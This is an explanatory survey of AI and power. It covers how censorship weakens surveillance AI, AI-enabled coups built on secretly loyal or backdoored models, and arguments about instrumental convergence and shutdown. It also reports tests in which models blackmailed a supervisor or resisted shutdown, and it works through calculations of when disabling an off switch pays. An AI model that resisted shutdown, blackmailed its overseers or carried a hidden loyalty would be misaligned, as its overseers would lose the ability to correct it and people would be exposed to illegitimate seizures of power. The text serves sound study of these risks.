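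### Does censorship starve the censor?

The same control of text may weaken a ruler's own AI. Frightened citizens stop writing what they think, so a program that learns from their posts will have few examples of real dissent and may fail to recognise it in a crisis. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that open discussion in democracies supplies some of the missing data, which helps dictatorships build tools of repression. It also argues that censorship and propaganda from dictatorships distort AI built in democracies.

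The political scientist Eddie Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, to test how self-censorship affects a model that a Chinese company had used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, explains that self-censorship had left serious blind spots, and that adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped. Adding text from Chinese speakers discussing similar subjects on Twitter, where China's censors had no power, did help. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang calls this a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which heavier repression makes the AI less accurate.

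Law is more doubtful that posts from Western sites can repair the censor's model, because people inside China write in puns and code words that rarely appear on those sites. Both accounts can be true if Twitter posts improve the model without fully repairing it. Some dissent also contains no words for a filter to catch, such as the blank sheets of paper that demonstrators held up to protest China's Covid restrictions.

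AI could also distort the ruler's own judgement. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could undermine dictatorships by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). It was replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had suggested that AI would turn the concentration of information in one place from a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships into an advantage. Bad data come from officials as well as from frightened citizens. *Juking the Stats* describes how central governments use economic figures to judge local officials, which gives those officials a reason to falsify them. An AI that learns from inflated harvest figures will plan for more grain than there is.

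The data problem limits some uses of AI much more than others. Facial recognition can identify who was standing in a square even if those people censor what they say. A commenter on Farrell's post argued that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially reliable information about public opinion, thanks in part to a loyal elite and close ties between party and army. A government can stay in power for a long time while misunderstanding its people if it can still stop them from organising.

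AI might also weaken one old cause of bad information. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator who represses his opponents and so has more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, who are more likely to let him make disastrous decisions. An AI adviser could be both loyal and competent, but he would have to reward it for telling him unwelcome things. If he rewards only answers that please him, he will train it to flatter him and will make the same mistakes. Farrell and colleagues put "more dangerous" in their subtitle, and that phrase fits a deluded ruler with an effective police force better than it fits a weak ruler.

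### When orders need no people

In December 2024 South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers hung back. Legislators got inside, some by climbing the fence, and within hours they voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave some of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

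*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI instead of human supporters. The report is mainly about systems that can do most jobs, including military ones, at least as well as people. It describes three ways such systems would help someone take power.

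The simplest way for a ruler to take or keep power with AI is to fill an institution with AI workers that obey its leader. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads some power through society. If a head of state could replace these people with machines that put his orders above the law, no one carrying out those orders would hesitate. Loyal AI could also serve him outside the army, for example by searching tax or police records for compromising material about every opponent at once.

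A leader who can't openly demand such obedience might arrange it secretly. An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its customers and obey the law, but would help one person or group when it had the chance. Human spies have to be recruited and placed one at a time, but a million copies of one compromised model can work in different offices. Government officials or foreign agents could try to plant a loyalty like this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the leaders of AI companies, who have the easiest access to training.

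The remaining danger is exclusive access to superior abilities. If AI learns to do AI research better than people can, the first company to build such AI may improve its systems much faster than its rivals. A few executives or officials could then reserve the best systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. They would have the equivalent of a vast staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, and nobody else would have anything comparable.

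Knowledge matters a lot in this last case, since the group can devise plans and weapons that others don't understand. It matters much less when a ruler uses openly loyal AI workers, because military officers already know how to surround a parliament. Yoon's problem was that the people he sent made little effort to carry out his orders.

AI workers would also make a plot easier to hide. A plot that needs many people is likely to be exposed, by the same formula that the discussion of information hazards applied to many holders of a dangerous power. If a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If three people and a large number of machines can do the job, the chance that all three keep quiet is 97%. The machines might expose the plot too, but copies of one model, unlike the soldiers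 in a regiment, are likely to behave alike, so a plotter who has tested one copy thoroughly can predict fairly well how the rest will behave.

### From a company to a coup

One of the report's paths begins when an AI company's systems become good enough to replace its researchers and the chief executive lets most of the staff go. The layoffs make commercial sense and needn't be part of any plan, but they remove nearly everyone who might have noticed something odd about the next model.

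She then tells her AI researchers to make that model secretly loyal to her. The model has to behave well whenever anyone examines it. There is some evidence that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment supports only part of this scenario, because a rule about dates is far simpler than loyalty to a person.

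The secretly loyal model helps design its successor and passes on the loyalty. After a few generations, every product the company sells has the same loyalty, and no human apart from the chief executive knows. The products are the best available, so the government buys them for its ministries and eventually for its drones and military robots. Inspectors test them first, but the company may be far ahead of them technically, and the inspectors may be using AI tools descended from the same model.

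When enough of the armed forces run on these systems, she gives the order. The machines may only need to seize a few important places and stop other units from intervening, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed in their barracks. Afterwards, the loyal systems already in the ministries keep the government running, so a walkout by civil servants matters much less than it would today.

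A company leader could also use AI to hack into military robots that somebody else built and take control of them. Or her AI systems could design new weapons and run the factories that make them, with no human workers to alert the authorities.

An elected head of state could skip much of this, because he already commands the army and appoints the people who run the ministries. He could insist that new military systems obey him directly and describe this as a clear chain of command. AI could also help him find gaps in the constitution, write propaganda for each district and investigate his opponents until elections no longer threatened him. He might never need to send troops into the streets. Such practices can begin outside dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* notes that governments without an authoritarian history have also expanded their surveillance systems.

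### Would armies and officials allow it?

All of the report's ways to take or keep power through the armed forces depend on someone letting machines control enough force to affect the outcome. Generals have good reasons to refuse. Many of them would lose their jobs if the army were fully automated, and professional soldiers tend to distrust equipment they can't inspect or override. Officials who fear for their own positions can delay a purchase for years.

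Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that competition may overcome this caution. If a rival country's drones react faster because no human has to approve each move, a general who insists on approval may lose the battle. Replacement can also happen gradually, with a sensible reason for every step, so there may be no single moment when officers realise they have become unnecessary. And soldiers could buy a weapon without knowing that it has a secret loyalty.

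The evidence from China shows that AI has only partly replaced police and censors. Police departments hired fewer people after they bought facial recognition, but they kept hiring. Censorship still requires human reviewers, even though the censors' employer has few scruples about automation and a strong incentive to save money. Human resistance is therefore more likely to delay a coup of this kind than to prevent one. A delay is still valuable if people use it to install safeguards.

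The report proposes several safeguards. Developers should set rules against using AI to seize power and build systems that follow those rules even when a leader orders otherwise, so that the systems are aligned with the law as well as with the leader. Independent experts should examine models for secret loyalties, and more than one group should have access to the most capable systems. Governments should buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers, so that one compromised model can't control everything. These safeguards are easier to arrange before anyone has a decisive advantage, because a leader who already has one can refuse them.

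### Rivals with their own AI

Other people will have AI as well. If a president's opponents, the courts and the press have systems as good as his, they can use them to look for illegal orders, expose propaganda and warn one another. Rival companies can test each other's products. This is a strong objection to scenarios where one person has AI and everyone else is helpless, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar largely accept it. They think the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of its competitors, and they propose sharing access to prevent that. Open-weight models might also help, though they give power to people nobody has vetted.

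However, people with equally good software can still have unequal physical power, and how that power is divided matters at least as much as how intelligence is divided. A judge with an excellent AI can prove within minutes that the president has broken the law, but if the president's robots are outside the courthouse, the judge needs somebody to remove them.

Foreign rivals protect citizens even less. A government with advanced AI might stop a neighbouring dictator from invading, but governments have rarely been willing to fight a war to free another country's people, and they would be particularly reluctant if the dictator had nuclear weapons. The government's AI could even make a coup in the neighbouring country more likely by giving generals there a reason to automate their forces quickly.

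### Revenue and the usefulness of citizens

A ruler who depends on taxes has some interest in keeping his subjects productive, and they have some power over him because they can stop working. Repression also costs him money. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive, and traders and engineers need it as much as dissidents do.

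Surveillance can also bring in some money. Beraja and colleagues also followed companies that won their first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, a 49% increase. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One plausible reason is that police contracts give companies access to huge collections of face data, which they can use to improve other products.

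Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help AI companies grow, and better AI helps suppress later unrest. This loop strengthens the government, but the government still depends on its citizens because the money for these purchases comes from an economy full of human workers.

AI that could do most jobs would give rulers much more power, almost entirely by supplying obedient labour rather than secret knowledge. Some governments that live off oil already need little from their taxpayers, and AI workers could put many more in that position. If machines ran the farms, factories and power stations, a general strike would do the ruler little harm. He might still feed everybody, since that would be cheap, but people would have lost one of their main ways of making him do it.

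### Why such a regime might last

Ordinary dictators have most to fear from the people around them. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Milan Svolik (2009) examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A dictator needs generals and ministers to rule, and each of them is a possible replacement.

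A ruler with AI workers in place could dismiss even the supporters who helped him take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this to make his position more stable than any earlier dictator's, because no human group would have the means to remove him. Protesters would face AI police that do not tire or feel sympathy. In East Germany and Tunisia, anger built up quietly before mass protests brought down the government, but an AI system that watched everybody might find the first few organisers before a crowd formed.

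Small changes in a government's yearly risk of falling make a large difference over time. Suppose a dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of surviving for 50 years. If AI cuts the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance of survival rises to about 78%. These yearly risks are invented, and nobody knows how far AI would really reduce them. But even a partial reduction could let a bad government outlast everyone who remembers a different one.

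Death has always limited personal rule, and a ruler's last months often set off a struggle among his possible successors. A ruler with machines that obeyed him could name an heir and order the machines to obey only that heir. He could even order them to keep enforcing his laws after his death, and then no living person might be able to change those laws.

Such a regime could still fall. Its ruler might be badly informed, for the reasons Farrell and colleagues give, and blunder into a war or a famine. A flaw in one widely used model could disable the police and the army at the same time, whereas a human army seldom fails everywhere at once. Foreign powers might also interfere with its supply of computer chips.

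The ruler would also depend completely on the machines obeying him. A dictator who distrusts a general can have another general watch the first, and he understands both men's fears and ambitions fairly well because they are human. If all his soldiers run on the same model, he can't easily use some of them to check the others. He has to be right about what the model will do once nobody else can stop it, including if he tries to replace it.

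## Why an AI might try to preserve itself

If a ruler's soldiers all run on one AI model, they might resist being switched to another. They might do so because someone made survival their goal, because the model learned the behaviour from human writing, or because staying in operation helps them achieve their other goals.

The ruler could cause the problem himself by ordering his AI police to keep running whatever happens, so that no rebel can switch them off. He may later be unable to switch them off either. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, treats a system whose main goal is to survive and reproduce as the most dangerous kind. Evolution gave animals a strong survival instinct because those without one soon died out, and Bengio urges developers not to build anything similar into machines. Some may be tempted to, because many researchers are drawn to the idea of creating a human-like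 being.

A language model can also learn to preserve itself by imitating human writing, without anyone intending it. Novels and news reports are full of people who fight for their lives, and computers in science fiction often plead with the people who come to unplug them, or lock them out. If a model's situation resembles such a scene, it may continue the scene in the usual way, and if it has the right tools, it can lock people out in reality. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considered that an AI might inherit human motives, but he was thinking of a digital copy of a human brain rather than a model trained on human writing.

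An AI might pursue survival as an instrumental goal, staying in operation only because this helps with its other goals. This requires no order or story, which makes it harder to remove. A ruler can try to withdraw an order, and a developer can change the stories a model learns from, but here there is no separate survival goal to delete. The behaviour should stop when survival no longer helps, whereas a habit copied from fiction might appear even then, so researchers can test models for this difference.

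### From a chess robot to a general claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the instrumental argument early on, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he asked how a robot that only plays chess could do harm. He answered that it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and take other people's resources.

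The robot can behave this way without fearing anything. It can't play chess once it is off, so any plan that ends with someone turning it off is bad for its goal. Omohundro assumes only that the system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so his argument applies whether engineers build it from neural networks or from programs that prove theorems.

He expects such systems to protect their goals too. Suppose somebody changes an agent's goal from collecting books to burning them. Judged by the original goal, this is worse than shutting the agent down, which would only stop it from collecting more books.

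Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do so. He splits the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost any final goal. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

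He thought an agent would have this reason to survive only if its final goal extended some way into the future, so that it could still act on the goal later. He also thought that preserving its goals would often matter more to a software agent than preserving itself. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy pursues the same goal. Self-preservation in software might therefore mean making copies or resisting retraining, and protecting the off switch could fail to prevent either.

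A modest goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly in case it had made a mistake, gathering more resources for each check. The benefit of another check soon becomes tiny, but the agent would carry on if it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside.

### What shutdown costs an agent

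A short calculation shows how strong the instrumental reason can be. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it works. It discounts the future by 0.99, which means that a point one step away is worth 0.99 points now and a point two steps away is worth 0.99². After each step there is a 5% chance that someone shuts the agent down for good, so it has a 95% chance of reaching the next one. Each step therefore adds 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 times as much to the expected total as the step before:

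1 + 0.9405 + 0.9405² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 16.8

If shutdown is impossible, the total is:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

Removing the risk of shutdown is worth about 83 points to the agent, roughly five times what it otherwise expects to earn. This is true whether the points stand for chess games or grains of sand, and it doesn't require the agent to want to live.

Suppose the agent can now try to disable its off switch. If it succeeds, nobody can ever shut it down. If it fails, its operators shut it down at once and it gets no more reward. Trying is the better choice if the chance of success multiplied by 100 is more than 16.8, so a 17% chance is enough. The table shows the same calculation for an agent that gives much less weight to future reward and for one whose task ends after three steps.

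| Agent | Expected points with the risk of shutdown | Points without the risk | Chance of success needed to make resisting pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless task, discount 0.99 | 16.8 | 100 | 17% |
| Endless task, discount 0.5 | 1.90 | 2 | 95% |
| Three-step task, discount 0.99 | 2.83 | 2.97 | 95% |

All three agents would prefer that nobody could shut them down, but only the agent with an endless task and a long time horizon has a reason to take a serious risk to prevent it. The strength of an agent's reason to avoid shutdown therefore depends heavily on its goal. The calculation also assumes that the agent gets points only for work it does itself. If its goal is for the floor to be swept, no matter who does it, and an equally good robot will replace it, the agent loses nothing by being shut down.

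The agent must also be able to plan. It has to recognise that people can shut it down, work out how a shutdown would affect its future points and find a way to prevent it. An ordinary chess program cannot do this, because it only compares positions on a board and none of its moves affects the power supply.

Finally, the agent must gain more by resisting shutdown than it loses. If guarding the switch took up more than 83% of its working time, it would do better to accept the risk of shutdown. A developer could also deduct 90 points for tampering, but that would work only if the deduction covered every way of avoiding shutdown, including persuading the operator to go home early. Omohundro expects a capable system to look for a way around such a barrier.

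### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The calculation covers a few invented agents, while *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the best behaviour across all possible goals. It uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a world with a limited number of states and actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward as any other.

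A hypothetical robot is in a hallway with four doors and must go through one of them. One door leads to the off state, which the robot can never leave. The others lead to a red, a green and a blue room, and it can stay in any of them forever. We assume that only the robot's average reward over the long run matters, so only where it ends up counts.

There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places. In six of them, the off state gets the 4, so the robot's optimal policy is to switch itself off. In the other 18, or three quarters, it should avoid the off state. With 999 rooms instead of three, the off state would be the best place in only one order out of a thousand.

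Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose the states where an agent could end up form two separate groups, and relabelling the states turns the smaller group into part of the larger one. If an arrangement of rewards makes the smaller group better, swapping the labels gives an arrangement that makes the larger group better, so at least as many arrangements favour the larger group. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, which puts it in the smaller group.

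Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can do from a given state, on average, across many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, the average of a single draw, and the hallway has a power of ⅘, the average of the best of four. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is a way of seeking power. They also apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, where avoiding an immediate death is optimal under most scoring systems if the other rules stay the same.

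The theorem alone is not enough to predict what a trained model will do. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks the agent cannot see the whole state of the world. In one small environment they constructed, the move that gave an agent more power had only a one-in-three chance of being the best.

"Most" in the theorem means most of the 24 orders, with each counted once, as if a developer picked one at random. But developers choose rewards deliberately. In the hallway, they could give the off state the highest reward, but then the robot would never do any work. Turner and colleagues suspect that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

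Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the model may never adopt the reward as a goal. For example, a robot trained in a building without an off switch may do nothing about the switch in the next building.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly closes this gap by extending the result from optimal policies to any procedure that chooses by the expected value of outcomes and that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained agents and predicts that they will tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. Experiments are needed to find out how far they optimise that reward.

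### A reason to leave the switch alone

A goal can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper looks for a different kind of goal that might give an agent a reason to accept shutdown, and proposes a robot that tries to satisfy a human but isn't sure what she wants.

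Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. It can disable its off switch and act, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait. If the human knows the action's true value, she lets the robot go ahead when the action is good and switches it off when the action is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

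Waiting for the human's decision earns the robot 6 points more than its next best choice, switching itself off, because the robot learns something from that decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never the worse choice if the human always makes the right decision by her own preferences. It is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

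But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which is still better than doing nothing. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting for a human who is wrong one time in ten is worth 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.45, so the robot does slightly better by disabling the switch. A robot that is completely certain the action is good has no reason to wait for a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

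Sometimes a robot is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot might be confident and wrong, and treat competent adults like the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version of the problem where the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences. When her reasoning is imperfect, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

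Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The robot also has less reason to wait for the human if it can learn the human's wishes another way. It might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

The off-switch game's biggest assumption is that the robot's goal is to give the human what she wants. A chess robot gains nothing from her opinion, because the number of games it plays doesn't depend on whether she approves. The off-switch game therefore shows how a robot that already has the assumed goal could remain correctable, but not how to give a robot that goal. Correctability also offers little protection if the person the robot serves is a dictator.

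### Instincts and incentives

Steven Pinker and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun think that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting human psychology onto them. People and other animals have instincts for survival and dominance because evolution favoured ancestors that had them. Machines did not evolve this way, so in their view a machine will not care whether it survives unless somebody makes it care.

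This objection works well against the assumption that intelligence brings a desire to live, and Bostrom likewise warns against expecting human motives in machines. But it doesn't apply to the shutdown calculation, where the agent has no instincts and resists only because it can't earn points while it is off.

Bengio adds that competition could select among AI designs somewhat as evolution selects among living things. Companies and armies try many designs and copy the ones that perform best, and these may well be the more autonomous ones. An AI might also find a way to control its own reward, as a rat does when it can press a lever that stimulates the pleasure centre of its brain. Bengio fears that such a system might put its own survival first to keep the reward coming. Omohundro thinks this depends on how designers write the goal. A chess robot that tries to increase the number in its record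 of wins has a reason to tamper with the record, but one that tries to win actual games does not.

### Does power help with most goals?

Some philosophers accept that an agent can have instrumental reasons but doubt that these reasons lead to disaster. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. On the account Sharadin favors, an action promotes a goal only compared with another action. Opening an umbrella promotes staying dry compared with standing in the rain without one, but not compared with standing under a canopy.

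Taking over every power station on Earth might similarly help an AI calculate the digits of pi, compared with having no electricity, but it is much less clear that this would help more than buying electricity. Sharadin concludes that acquiring extreme amounts of power or resources doesn't generally promote a goal better than acquiring moderate amounts. Trying to overpower humanity also has drawbacks, and an AI may have more direct ways to reach its goal.

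Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AI far more capable than people, while the benefits could be very high. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals. An agent that wants to maximise pleasure everywhere can always use another power station, whereas someone who wants to have fun tonight has little use for a second one. An agent that has a better method may still use a worse one as well, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

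These replies are convincing for a vastly superior AI with an open-ended goal, but much less so for an agent that books a flight and then stops. Sharadin's argument is also weaker against self-preservation than against world conquest, because an agent with an unfinished task is clearly more likely to finish it by staying on than by letting someone turn it off, and staying on may require only copying a file.

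Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, criticises a different step, the inference that an AI will seek power because power would be useful to it. Something can be valuable to have without being sensible to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

To test the claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Sia might want something that no human language can describe. If she faces a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of desires that would lead her to resist shutdown, there is an opposite set that would lead her to accept it.

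Gallow finds some biases once there are more options or later choices. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because an uncertain action averages over many outcomes and so is rarely the best choice or the worst. In one illustration with three options, she has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. Sia also tends to keep her present desires and to prefer actions that give her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence or resources, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to keep one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

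Gallow's results are compatible with the hallway example because the two describe different choices. The robot in the hallway cares only about where it ends up, and three of the four doors keep it running. Sia may also care about how she gets there. For example, she might dislike interrupting her calculations to fight off an engineer. But if resisting shutdown opens up many later choices, the bias towards future choices that Gallow describes pushes Sia towards staying on, like the robot.

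Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply briefly that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas an AI in the real world would make a long series of them. They add that Gallow's discussion of such series doesn't contradict instrumental convergence. This reply is fair but limited. They also claim that taking power would have few downsides for a superior AI, and Gallow has a good answer to that. What counts as a downside depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can know that the downsides are small without knowing what the AI wants.

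The assumption of random desires matters more. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument but suggests that an AI is more likely to want to do the task it was trained for. Companies train systems to do useful work, which a system can't do while it is off. An AI's actual goals should therefore favour staying on more often than random ones do, at least until the work is finished. But developers can also train a system to accept shutdown, and we can't judge how well that works by studying random desires.

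*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may not predict much, because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goal. A general and a banker, for instance, could each envy the other's position. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

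### Agents that follow habits

The arguments so far depend on an AI weighing outcomes and choosing the best. A trained system may instead work from many habits, each of which takes over in certain situations because it earned reward in similar ones. People similarly brake at a red light without thinking about their life goals. An AI that works from habits might never add up its future points, and so might never detect that shutdown would reduce the total by 83.

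Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a network can learn to plan even if its designers didn't build in a planner, and that planning is too useful for a highly capable AI to lack. They add that a system without plans could still be dangerous, because training selects habits that work, and gaining power often works. Many people would probably take control of humanity if they could do so safely, and some might act from habits that had brought them power in the past.

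Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point about planning is the stronger one, since developers already reward models for completing long tasks. They support their point about habits with Turner and colleagues' result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. But that theorem describes optimal policies under particular conditions, and a bundle of habits may be far from optimal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument for a takeover credible but say that establishing it would take extensive experimental evidence. They also accept that AI systems that rely on habits, or have goals with a clear end, may be less inclined to seek extreme power.

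They have a fallback argument that doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Suppose people learned that superhumanly intelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and could enslave or destroy humanity if they chose. Even if every theory about the aliens' motives turned out to be wrong, the situation would be far too dangerous for comfort. This is a good reason for caution, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would try to preserve itself.

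### What knowledge contributes

Carl Franzen's hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, an AI could know everything about human happiness and still care only about grains of sand. Bostrom argues that this is possible even if some beliefs do motivate people, because an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides them. His thesis concerns what is possible, so a particular AI may still turn out to value people, but this would be because of its training, since intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

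Knowledge can still determine whether an agent acts on a goal it already has. Suppose the agent with the endless task doesn't know that anyone can shut it down. It expects 100 points whatever it does about the switch, so it leaves the switch alone. Learning of the 5% risk of shutdown gives it a reason to resist, but if resisting has only a 10% chance of success, it does better to keep working. A wiring diagram that raises the chance to 50% makes resisting the better choice. An agent with three steps of work left would need a 95% chance of success to make resisting worthwhile, so the same diagram would not change what it does.

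## What tests and incidents show about self-preservation in AI systems

An agent with unfinished work has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't finish if it is switched off. A model that learned from stories about rebellious computers may resist even without such a reason. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on what language models do when someone is about to switch them off. The same model may resist often in one experiment and almost never in another, depending on the set-up.

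### Blackmail in a fictional office

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models worked as office agents and faced replacement. Thorstad (2026) describes the best-known one in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The model could read a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to disclose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time, according to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blogger who summarised Anthropic's later work.

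Anthropic tested 16 models and varied the reasons they might have for doing harm. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) highlights two of the results. The threat of replacement was enough on its own to produce harmful actions. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak confidential documents, so self-preservation was not the only reason models did harm in these scenarios.

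The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the experiment as weak evidence of self-preservation. Models sometimes justified their actions by citing the company's interests instead of their own, and harmful action was the only way to keep their goal in the scenario. A model that treats such a scenario as a puzzle will arrive at the harmful action because the designers left no other solution.

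Claude Opus 4 also used blackmail more often when it described the scenario as real. Zhang and colleagues cite a rate of 55.1% in those runs, compared with 6.5% in runs where it called the scenario a test. Both figures are far below 96%, so they presumably come from a different version of the experiment. Models may behave better when they detect a test, in which case tests understate the danger. Or a model already heading towards blackmail may be more likely to describe the scenario as real.

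### Mathematics problems and an off switch

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a short program. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

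When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under firmer instructions. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, since Zhang and colleagues say the rate also depended on where Palisade placed the instruction.

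In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offered a more ordinary explanation, that the models could not tell which instruction took priority. The company's researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around the computer before complying. They then changed the instructions step by step and ran each version 1,000 times.

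| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace you and your machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown request comes only after the answers are in) | 100% |

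The third version of the instructions explained how to comply because Gemini had sometimes stopped responding altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. Some of what had been counted as resistance was therefore probably an attempt to comply. The clearer instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, which showed no resistance in 500 runs each.

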